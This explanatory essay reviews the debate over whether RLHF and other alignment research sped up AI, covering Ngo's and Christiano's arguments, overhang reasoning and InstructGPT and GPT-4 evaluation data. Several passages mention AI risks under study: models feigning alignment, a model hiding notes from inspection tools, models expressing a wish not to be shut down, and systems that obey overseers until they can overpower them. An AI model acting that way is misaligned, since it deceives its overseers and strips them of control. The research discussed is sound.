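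In Ngo's account, Christiano and a few others began with theories about how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, and worked on RLHF as a step toward putting those theories into practice. Amodei then argued for building larger language models, partly because alignment researchers needed better models to work with. Each justification depended on the one before it, and Ngo says the more ambitious supervision methods that were supposed to justify the rest mostly never came. He sees very little in OpenAI's RLHF papers that a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done differently.

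Ngo's clearest example is Anthropic's first paper, which described training a general-purpose assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to align, rather than improving the behavior of one that people already used. The result was the predecessor of Claude, its commercial product.

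Ngo is especially critical of researchers who said that somebody else would build such systems anyway. In 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a chat model trained with RLHF, and people who considered themselves safety researchers were deeply involved in all three. If each group went ahead because it expected the others to, each may have been right, but together they produced the outcome they called inevitable. Ngo compares them to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble and plans to sell just before it bursts. That plan depends on what others do, and the investor's own purchases help inflate the bubble.

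He concludes that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now identifies work that is reliably good for the world, and that people should stop using the term as a rallying cry. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad, because he does not trust himself to calculate its overall effect on the world. He is troubled that a community set out to advance safety faster than capabilities and, in his view, did the opposite. He does not think people with such a record should be trusted with great power.

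Two of the replies suggest that Ngo goes too far in calling the boundary meaningless. One came from a researcher who had worked on *Safetywashing*, a study of tests that AI developers use to measure safety. Scores on about half of the tests, including those for human preferences, rose closely with general capabilities. This supports much of what Ngo says about preference training, but the other half measured something more distinct from capabilities. The researcher recommended reporting the correlation for each test, which would give people a measurement to use instead of arguing over terms.

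Marks, in the other reply, agreed that the line between alignment and capabilities is blurred but thought this was normal, because anyone who studies one will run into questions about the other, and avoiding those questions is poor science. He also defended starting with RLHF, a simple method, before trying more ambitious ones. If researchers had started with debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them, a success would not have shown whether the arguments had helped or whether the human judgments alone would have done as well. Marks's point explains why a sincere safety researcher might have produced the same papers as Ngo's imaginary capabilities researcher, but it does not make the papers less useful to AI companies.

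### Whether the researchers could have foreseen it

The developers' 2016 and 2017 papers show that they foresaw part of the effect, but Amodei expected any acceleration to be minor. To show that the harm was foreseeable, critics need evidence that a careful person could have predicted a large effect.

Habryka says he had argued the point for two years, which is some evidence. But he said this after ChatGPT came out, when the role of RLHF was easier to see. What he wrote or said before then would be stronger evidence.

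There is better evidence that some researchers held back ideas because they worried about speeding up AI. Jan Kulveit described an early 2023 meeting of his research group in Prague, which studies the alignment of complex systems. The group discussed how language models were limited by having no space to work through a problem, as people do on paper, and what might make them better at acting on their own. These looked like easy ways to improve capabilities, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theory. Ngo gives two similar cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped publishing its research by default. An independent researcher known as Janus knew more than a year before most of the field that models do better when they write out their reasoning, but did not widely publicize it.

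Researchers could therefore hold back, though doing so may have achieved little. Another reader, who had urged the research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about written-out reasoning, was no longer sure this had made any difference and might not do it again. Kulveit added that holding back had a downside, because researchers get no credit for discoveries they don't publish. His group had trouble keeping staff and raising money between 2023 and 2025.

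A reader then countered that Yudkowsky, a harsh critic of AI companies, had publicly praised OpenAI's work on RLHF. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him somewhat toward the view that RLHF "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight". According to a correction in the same discussion, though, Yudkowsky was praising the 2020 paper on summaries, particularly its experiment measuring how the method broke down when training pursued the reward model's score too hard. He was pleased that researchers had anticipated a failure and tested for it. This makes the evidence weaker than it first appears, because praise for that test doesn't show what he expected the method to do for the AI business.

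### The charge of motivated reasoning

Ngo's most serious charge is that many researchers deceived themselves. There are always many stories about what would have happened without a particular piece of work, and nobody can check them. A person who wants a well-paid, prestigious job at an AI company can therefore usually find a story in which taking it makes the world safer. Ngo includes himself, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He was also horrified to find that he had once downvoted a post critical of such companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

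His main example is the argument that a delay builds up an overhang, or unused potential for progress, which developers may then exploit suddenly. If so, steady progress now could be safer than a jump later. Ngo says that safety-minded people used this argument to defend better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that some other limit would hold back the overall pace. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit was always something that no safety researcher had yet found a reason to remove.

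Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ngo that faster progress in algorithms would prevent an overhang in computing power. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman also planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

One critic of the essay replied that Ngo had misunderstood the overhang argument. Everyone agreed that working faster now would bring powerful AI sooner, the critic said, but people who made the argument expected it to arrive when the world had fewer chips. AI would then pass through its most dangerous stage more slowly, leaving more time to respond. This position is coherent, and someone could hold it sincerely. Altman's chip plans, if Ngo describes them correctly, are evidence about Altman, not about everyone who found the argument convincing.

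A critic in the same exchange argued that most of the researchers Ngo accuses admitted that faster progress was bad in itself but thought that other benefits outweighed it. To show that they reasoned badly by their own standards, Ngo would have to compare the harms with the benefits. Ngo replied that he did not feel able to, because the case for the work rests on alternatives that are so hard to evaluate. He proposed that the community treat appeals to such alternatives as rationalization unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticizing an employer.

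His critic thought this rule would demand too much conformity and rule out many good plans. It would also be a problem for Ngo's own side, because the claim that RLHF sped up AI is speculation about what would have happened without RLHF, and the rule should discount that too.

Ngo also withdrew his accusation that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers add data and computing power. Readers told him that OpenAI had kept the paper back for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and senior author. The retraction does not clear Amodei of the wider charge, but it shows how easily someone can misjudge motives by inferring them from outcomes.

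Several readers offered explanations for the conduct Ngo criticizes that do not involve self-deception. Researchers have less reason to regret making AI systems more capable if they expect those systems to do most alignment research in the future, or if they care more about how good the future will be if humanity survives than about raising the odds of survival. Another reader suggested that competitive fields promote people who seek power, in which case the conduct of leading figures is weak evidence about everyone else.

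Kulveit's view was closer to Ngo's. He thinks people seldom decide to do harm for money, and that more often their beliefs shift until the rewarded choice looks harmless or even helpful. In his view, being intelligent only helps them find better justifications. This is plausible as general psychology, but it applies to critics as well. One reader said that Ngo's contrarian essays had brought him a lot of status, and that he too might be following incentives.

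A better test would be to find people whose choices went against their interests. One reader noted that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organization doing theoretical alignment research. This was an odd move if they were motivated by prestige and money. Ngo answered that a few years at a leading company bring most of the prestige available there, so leaving afterward also fits his account. He may be right, but if both staying and leaving fit his account, neither is good evidence of what these researchers wanted.

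Marks restated Ngo's case without discussing motives. In his version, he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, so if their work made things worse, he should change what he does. He accepted that he would have made many of the same choices and that alignment research had often made AI more commercially valuable. But he did not think Ngo had shown that the safety benefits were close to zero, and said that a convincing demonstration of this would make him substantially rethink his career.

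## The case that the work was worth doing and sped up AI only slightly

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out and two years after he left OpenAI. He argued that the early work was valuable for safety, that it sped up AI very little (by a few days, he later guessed), and that holding it back would have been a poor way to slow AI down.

### Why start with a simple method

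Christiano's case rests on his view, held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, then train it to choose actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to get away with behaving badly. But most of the remedies he could imagine also required systems to learn from scarce, expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such learning was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong afterward.

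He hoped that a working version would get people to study the harder problems. Suppose a language model often gives rude or irrelevant answers. If a researcher warns that preference training might teach it to deceive its labelers, the warning will sound speculative, because nobody has tried preference training and the model has plenty of cruder faults. Once preference training has removed those faults, the researcher can look for deception and show others any examples they find.

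Christiano also thought safety researchers put too much faith in weak arguments about how RLHF would fail, and would learn more by building it. Much of the earlier alignment work mattered only if learning from human feedback took an impractical amount of feedback. If a practical amount was enough, as the 2017 experiments suggested, researchers could turn to other problems.

More ambitious proposals use many of the same components. Debate still needs a way to train the arguing systems on a human judge's decisions. In recursive reward modeling, a proposal associated with Leike, people judge difficult work with help from AI assistants already trained on easier judgments. Someone assessing a long computer program might use one assistant to look for bugs and another to explain what each part does. Developers would train each assistant with its own reward model.

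The last benefit was engineering experience. Christiano said Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, including some that were little more than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges. Christiano thought researchers could build complicated systems by taking small steps and fixing problems as they appeared. He worried that a safety community that avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful might never learn how to put its ideas into practice.

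Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, gave overlapping reasons in 2022. She had just argued that training powerful AI on human feedback alone would probably lead to AI systems seizing control. She explained that researchers had still preferred human feedback to training a system only on automatic rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and waiting for it to become smart enough to follow instructions. They wanted AI companies to get used to relying on human judgment. They also needed a realistic baseline, because they could not show that a new method was better than human feedback until human feedback worked well. But she thought safety researchers should no longer spend much time refining the basic method. Her point about getting companies used to human judgment now looks weaker, because developers train leading models on automatic checks at a very large scale.

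All these benefits depend on researchers being able to learn about strong systems from the failures of weak ones. In December 2022 Christiano discussed this with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour expected many lab-tested methods to break in the real world. For example, a model with internet access could store notes online, out of reach of tools that inspect its internal workings. Christiano thought researchers could study most such problems in advance. If models that only pretend to be aligned turned out to be a problem, he gave better than even odds that researchers could study it in weaker systems first.

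Another objection is that some research has to be done in sequence. If a solution requires ten ideas that each take a year and build on the one before, a thousand researchers will still need ten years. *A note about differential technological development* argues that this kind of work is the bottleneck in alignment. According to the post, people who justify speeding up AI a little if alignment advances twice as much are in practice giving up years of sequential work for more work that many people can do at once.

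The objection is strong against anyone who sped up AI just to run more experiments, but weaker against early work on RLHF. If debate and similar methods really had to come after RLHF, starting on RLHF early was itself sequential progress. Christiano admitted that he had expected the next steps after RLHF to work on much smaller models than they did. He thought the best argument against the value of his work was that researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and studied other methods in the meantime.

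### How large the cost could be

Christiano expected safety research to speed up AI only slightly, because safety researchers are a small share of the field and are not trying to make AI more capable. Each additional researcher also adds less than the last, partly because researchers compete for the same ideas and computing power. In another discussion, he guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without considering its effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%.

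He offered these as rough starting points and accepted that the facts of a particular case could overturn them. This exception matters here because Habryka claims that RLHF removed an unusually important bottleneck. An average for all safety research cannot show whether he is right.

Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. Christiano's 1% figure already covers this, since he assumed that none of them worry about speeding up AI. Conjecture also argued that because progress is often exponential, a small early gain can bring disaster much closer.

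Readers pointed out that exponential growth does not work like this. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 10% brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether the milestone is two years away or ten. This is true even though the gap in capabilities created by the discovery keeps growing.

Conjecture's argument would be stronger if progress sped up further progress, for example because AI systems did more and more of the research. In a simple model of this, the growth rate rises in proportion to capabilities, and capabilities become infinite in a finite time. A 10% gain in capabilities shortens the time left before that point by about 9%. That is about eleven months if the point is ten years away but about one month if it is one year away, so early accelerations would remove the most time.

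Christiano also argued that AI companies were going to adopt RLHF anyway. A critic replied that his work had then done no good either. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering makes a difference by getting something done sooner or in a better way. This is a fair reply, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived a year earlier, both safety research and chat products got a year's head start, so he has to show that safety gained more from it. His reason is that his team did the work before it mattered much commercially, so the head start could help researchers while companies had less use for it.

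He also objected more generally to slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that paying taxes remains painful and the public opposes new ones. This might keep taxes down, but people would suffer more from the taxes they did pay. Similarly, avoiding RLHF might delay AI a little, but the systems companies built would be worse at following instructions.

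The comparison is convincing if companies will build powerful AI soon in any case, but less so if the delay is long enough to matter, because people who fear extinction would accept some annoying chatbots. Conjecture thought anyone who wanted to speed up AI for the sake of safety should meet a much higher standard of evidence, since money and prestige encourage people to find reasons to do it. One reader, who had worked in two alignment groups, replied that these incentives had not been strong in either, and that people had put far more effort into persuading safety researchers to be cautious.

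Christiano would rather critics object to companies deliberately generating hype than to safety research that makes products more useful. He praised Anthropic for training a chat model much like ChatGPT and using it for research without publicizing it, even though the company believed demonstrations would help it raise money. But a researcher who makes a product possible rarely decides when the company releases it, so the research and the release are harder to separate than he suggests.

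Some critics also worried that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, or give a model a deliberately weak human or AI overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He also thought that companies without RLHF would be more likely to use cruder fixes than to look for deeper solutions.

Others thought RLHF made models more dangerous than imitation did. One reader cited an Anthropic study in which preference-trained models expressed a desire not to be shut down. Another pointed out that large models without preference training behaved much the same way in that study. Christiano thought RLHF and imitation were probably about equally dangerous for equally useful models, but he was not sure.

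He accepted that if training on human judgments could never produce safe AI, even with improvements, most of the benefits he described would not be real. He thought existing arguments might justify a 50% chance that deceptive systems would emerge despite simple precautions, but not a 90% chance. Someone who starts at 90% has much less reason to value a first step toward training AI this way.

### The overhang argument

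Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

A made-up example shows how a delay might backfire. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at level 100, and from level 60 onward it shows early forms of the dangerous faults, which researchers can study. If work starts six years later, chips, money and know-how will have built up by then, so progress will be twice as fast.

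| | Early and gradual | Late and abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | Year 0 | Year 6 |
| Progress per year | 10 levels | 20 levels |
| Faults become visible (level 60) | Year 6 | Year 9 |
| AI becomes dangerous (level 100) | Year 10 | Year 11 |
| Time to study the faults | 4 years | 2 years |

The six-year delay postpones danger by only one year and halves the time for studying the faults. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much more useful those years of study are than earlier years. If each is worth w ordinary years, the early path provides the equivalent of 6 + 4w ordinary years and the late path provides 9 + 2w. The two are equal when w is 1.5, and the early path is better when w is higher.

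The result also depends on progress speeding up after the delay to catch up. If work started in year 6 but progress stayed at 10 levels a year, AI would become dangerous in year 16, and researchers would still have four years to study the faults. The delay would then be better no matter how useful those four years were.

Christiano made a similar calculation. He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring powerful AI closer by only half a year, because computing power, investment and training new researchers all take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later. If later years are twice as valuable, the gain equals the loss.

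He thought later time was more valuable because most of the effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. He told Alfour that he expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5% and doubted that people could turn the money into useful research. If Alfour is right, the later years are worth less and the overhang argument is weaker.

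Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. He would prefer that the first AI system able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. If companies could eventually raise $100 billion for one training run, they could increase spending tenfold after the $10 billion system but a hundredfold after the $1 billion system, which would have much larger and more sudden effects.

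*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which discusses proposals to pause AI development, distinguishes the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful from the claim that it would make a pause less helpful than it seems. Christiano made the second, weaker claim about RLHF, that the overhang would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He also thought faster AI progress had probably been good on balance until about the time of GPT-3, in 2020, and bad since then. He worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, so by his reckoning even a larger acceleration in those years might have done little harm.

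The argument depends on something limiting the pace on the early path, since otherwise an early start only brings the danger forward. Ngo's "bottleneck of the gaps" objection is that each advocate relies on a limit that others are working to remove. His examples in *What just happened?* include the difficulty of getting US visas for AI researchers. He also notes that Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, which suggests that early progress would compound.

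The supply of chips is the best remaining candidate for a limit, but Ngo thinks it has become less convincing because AI has attracted so much money. He cites an estimate that investment in AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. One of his readers, who once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now doubts that delaying the language model boom by four years would have made later progress much faster.

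Progress driven by software would be a bigger problem for the argument. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* estimates that software, including better algorithms and data, produced about half of AI progress over five years. It suggests that AI that could do all AI research might make software improve ten times as fast. Expensive experiments or the need to retrain models might prevent this, but neither is certain to.

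Suppose that progress from level 60 to level 100 is ten times as fast on both paths in the table. AI then becomes dangerous about five months after year 6 on the early path and about ten weeks after year 9 on the late path. The late path now gives almost three more years overall and only about ten weeks less for studying visible faults. For the early path to be better, a year spent studying visible faults would have to be worth more than 15 ordinary years.

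Ngo does not expect such a rapid acceleration. He criticizes people who do expect it but still justify past work by saying it reduced a hardware overhang. He says Christiano takes the possibility seriously too.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, also doubts that a shortage of chips would limit AI for long. The site, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data center uses as much as a small city, so AI has a lot of room to become more efficient. An AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might soon design algorithms and chips that let a thousand faster copies run. And if training takes more computing power than running the finished system, developers will have plenty of spare hardware once training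 ends.

A defender can answer that AI systems doing research would also need chips for their experiments, so fewer chips would still slow them down. This may be true, but the defender then has to assume that the need for experiments will outweigh the gains from better software, that developers would make up most of a delay, and that researchers would use the later years much better than the earlier ones. Critics have to assume that developers would not catch up so quickly, or that the last stretch will be abrupt whenever it begins.

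Christiano's case for RLHF in particular depends less on chips. He thought RLHF was an obvious idea that developers could adopt quickly once they needed it, so its absence was a particularly bad reason for AI progress to be slow. A new chip factory takes years to build, but OpenAI trained its reward models in far less time. If he is right, avoiding RLHF would have delayed AI only slightly. But if companies could have closed the gap that quickly, the overhang would also have been small, so the argument gives little support to the idea that developing RLHF early made the world much safer.

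### Safety work that improves the product

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the performance their models lost during preference training. *The case for a negative alignment tax* recommends looking for techniques that have the opposite effect and make AI both safer and more capable. The ideal technique would eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI and improve capabilities so much that every competitor would have to use it. The post describes RLHF as an early, weak example that has not solved alignment and probably won't keep working as systems become more powerful.

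Defenders of the work mainly argue that companies don't need a law or a conscientious manager to make them adopt a safety technique that improves their product. They expect companies to keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do, and a company under pressure may skip a safety measure that makes its product worse.

One reader objected that making AI better at what its trainers want may leave everyone else worse off. A social media company could use RLHF to train a moderator that removes spambots, but a scammer could use it to train spambots that sound human, and the reader thought the second task was easier. The authors replied that without techniques like RLHF, leading models might explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked. This is a real benefit while the developer controls the model, but Nielsen pointed out that other people with their own copy can undo the training.

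A larger difficulty is that competition rewards techniques that make products better, whether or not they also reduce the risk of extinction. RLHF clearly makes products better, so companies would have a reason to use it even if it did nothing to reduce that risk. Its wide use is therefore only weak evidence that it does.

OpenAI took a related position in a 2023 statement about its plans for AGI, writing that safety and capabilities often advance together. Critics such as Ngo think this kind of reasoning lets a company count almost any progress as safety work. Christiano's position is narrower than OpenAI's. He accepts safety research that happens to make AI more useful, but he has more sympathy for critics who object to building larger models to study their dangers. He thinks researchers could usually prepare their experiments and wait for the larger models to arrive.

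He also rejects the idea that improving or studying RLHF automatically counts as alignment research or does more good than harm. He wants researchers to show that a project addresses an important failure. For example, they might train a system to give correct answers to questions that people cannot easily check, or fix a model that gives false answers even though it seems to have learned the true ones. They might also create small versions of dangerous behavior, such as a system that obeys its overseer only until it can overpower that overseer.

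One critic compared such experiments to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Christiano replied that a weak AI system overpowering a weak overseer in a test does not create a similar danger. He thought outside oversight was reasonable for experiments that do carry real risks, because researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work. By his standard, a project that only makes a chatbot more pleasant would not count as alignment research, even if it used the same reward model.

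## How much preference training contributed to ChatGPT's success

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release, and could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster. Habryka credited most of this success to RLHF, which he called roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good dialogues.

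OpenAI had in fact changed four things since it released GPT-3 in 2020. It had a stronger base model, it used supervised fine-tuning, it used RLHF, and it gave the result away in a chat window that anyone could use. To measure the effect of one change, a researcher would have to vary it and leave the other three alone:

| Change | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Stronger base model | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the same further training and the same chat window |
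| Supervised fine-tuning | One base model with and without training on example answers |
| RLHF | One fine-tuned model before and after training on a reward model |
| Free chat window | One finished model offered free as a chatbot and sold through the API |

The public evidence does not show how much preference training contributed to ChatGPT's success. It consists of laboratory tests, most of which measure answer quality rather than the number of users, and comparisons between products that differed in several ways at once.

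The four contributions also need not add up to 100%. If people want a chatbot only when it both knows a great deal and does what they ask, removing either the base model's knowledge or the further training would lose most of the users. Each could then be responsible for most of the success. RLHF's contribution depends on how good a product OpenAI could have made with the next best method.

### InstructGPT's human evaluations

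The most useful measurements come from Ouyang and colleagues. They asked labelers to compare different models' answers to prompts from customers whose text they had not used in training. The labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. Most of the prompts came from people trying out early InstructGPT models, which gave later InstructGPT models an advantage. The researchers repeated the test with prompts people had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

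The InstructGPT paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo cites this result against Christiano in *What just happened?*, adding that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If that is right, the result would be strong evidence that RLHF achieved something imitation could not.

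But the larger model was plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues write that the two models have the same architecture and differ only in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data. The confusion probably comes from a chart that scores both GPT-3 and InstructGPT by how often their answers beat those of a third model, a supervised one with 175 billion parameters. The small InstructGPT model had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and GPT-3 had neither, so the famous comparison between them cannot show which kind of training mattered.

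Comparisons between models of equal size are more informative. The largest InstructGPT model competed against five alternatives, all with 175 billion parameters:

| Alternative | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on OpenAI's example answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
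| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on T0, another public collection | 79% |

The 73% in the third row is the best single estimate of what RLHF added. If RLHF had added nothing, the figure would have been about 50%.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a way to divide the credit between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. An 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.7 points, and a 73% preference for InstructGPT over the supervised model corresponds to a gap of 1.0. That leaves 0.7 for supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF would account for a little more than half of the improvement. This division is only approximate, because the same calculation puts GPT-3 with a good prompt slightly above the supervised model, while Ouyang and colleagues ranked it below on the basis of their other comparisons. The calculation also shows how much a good prompt could improve GPT-3. Two of the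 researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best one.

The third row compares InstructGPT with a different supervised model from the one its reinforcement learning started from. The supervised baseline had gone through its example answers 16 times, while the starting model had gone through them twice and had also continued some of GPT-3's original training. InstructGPT also learned from the labelers' rankings, while the baseline learned only from example answers. The 73% therefore measures the value of RLHF together with a good deal of extra human judgment.

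The last two rows show that changing the examples made about as much difference as adding RLHF. The researchers trained the FLAN and T0 versions on about a million examples each, compared with about 13,000 prompts for their own supervised model. Yet the FLAN version won only 30% of its comparisons with that model, and the T0 version 27%. Public collections contained many tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and answering factual questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

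### Judges who had helped to train the model

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organization METR, objected that InstructGPT was probably overfitted to its labelers, because OpenAI trained it on their judgments and then had them evaluate it. Ngo reports this objection in *What just happened?* and finds it plausible, but does not think it changes his argument much. The objection does matter for judging how much RLHF contributed, because RLHF trains a model to earn the labelers' approval, which is also what the evaluation measured.

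Ouyang and colleagues tested for this by hiring a second group of labelers who had supplied none of the training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers also divided their original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data.

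Such a small drop suggests that InstructGPT learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. It could still have learned tastes that the whole workforce shared, since the second group was hired through the same companies. The instructions given to labelers could also have shaped those tastes. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged so much partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

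Truthfulness depends less on taste. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%, but this comparison again combines the effects of RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. The two can be separated on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. With one style of prompt, an automatic grader judged 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% for the model with only supervised fine-tuning and 69% for InstructGPT.

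Those numbers greatly exaggerate RLHF's contribution by making it look responsible for nearly all the progress. InstructGPT's score fell to 49% with another prompt and 32% with a third. Ouyang et al. also thanked two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic grader overstated the gains. When people did the grading, the researchers described the improvement over GPT-3 as small but significant.

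### Lower test scores and a small training bill

The "alignment tax" on InstructGPT's test scores suggests that preference training did not make GPT-3 more capable in general. The table shows results for 175-billion-parameter models that saw no worked examples before answering. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF without GPT-3's original training mixed in | InstructGPT |
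|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

On DROP, supervised fine-tuning alone caused nearly all of the loss. When the prompt included four example passages with questions and answers, the supervised model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The supervised model could still do the task, so the training had probably changed how it answered without examples. Some other losses persisted even with examples. On translation, InstructGPT remained about three points below GPT-3.

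The training took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is the work of a computer that does a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 units. The supervised model took another 4.9 and InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6% as much as GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models would be better value than training larger ones.

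This supports Habryka's claim that language models had a bottleneck that a small team could remove. It gives less support to his view that RLHF in particular removed it, because supervised fine-tuning produced part of the improvement with less than a tenth of InstructGPT's compute. Neither figure includes the labelers' wages, but Ouyang and colleagues say collecting the data also cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3.

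### The GPT-3.5 models

ChatGPT's base model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which offers a closer comparison than the original GPT-3. The series included a base model, code-davinci-002, and two models that OpenAI developed from it for ordinary text. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on example answers written by people and on the model's own outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. For text-davinci-003, it added a reward model and reinforcement learning.

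*GPT-Fathom* (2023) ran many OpenAI models through the same tests and found that text-davinci-003 did about as well as its base model on most of them, or slightly worse. Supervised fine-tuning had greatly improved the weaker GPT-3, but stronger base models gained little from it or even got worse. This suggests that most of the knowledge and reasoning ChatGPT's users encountered was already in the base model. Christiano, who had seen direct comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, thought the advantage of RLHF was real but modest.

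Human judgments shaped both models. Text-davinci-002 learned from outputs selected using labelers' ratings, so it learned from human preferences without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The modest difference between the two models therefore supports Christiano's argument that OpenAI had a simpler substitute for full RLHF. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had collected no human ratings.

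Computer programming was an exception in *GPT-Fathom*, which found that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF helped models do in one attempt what they could already do in many. Suppose a base model writes a working program in 20% of its attempts. A user who can run 20 attempts and keep one that works has an almost 99% chance of success. If further training raises the success rate of a single attempt to 80%, the model may still be unable to solve any new kind of problem, but a customer who asks once will now usually get a program that works.

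### Ability and reliability

OpenAI reported a similar pattern for its next model in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company gave the multiple-choice parts of many exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the finished model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the further training had not substantially changed the base model's capabilities.

Behind the stable average, scores on individual exams moved in both directions:

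| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Law school admission test | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The chemistry exam has 60 questions, so its rise of almost 12 points means seven more correct answers.

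Multiple-choice exams also leave out much of what people pay for. A base model can pick the right letter when the format makes clear that a letter comes next, but it may not write a useful essay when asked. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* did not compare the two models on free-response questions because OpenAI's method probably favored a model that could follow instructions. The exams are therefore good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge, but they do not measure how much easier it made the model's existing knowledge to use.

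Christiano drew a related distinction between capability and usefulness. He thought RLHF did not seem to increase the kinds of capabilities that make AI dangerous, and that it affected the risk only indirectly, by making AI more useful. The distinction is clear for a model that answers one question at a time, but less clear for a system that carries out long tasks, because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row in about 35% of its attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 99%, it will complete them in about 90%. The system has not learned any new kind of step, but it can now be left to do work that it could not do reliably before.

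Later research suggests that the effect on test scores depends on how developers carry out each stage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) took language models from different points in their original training and trained them on mathematics with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by four to eight percentage points, and reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged.

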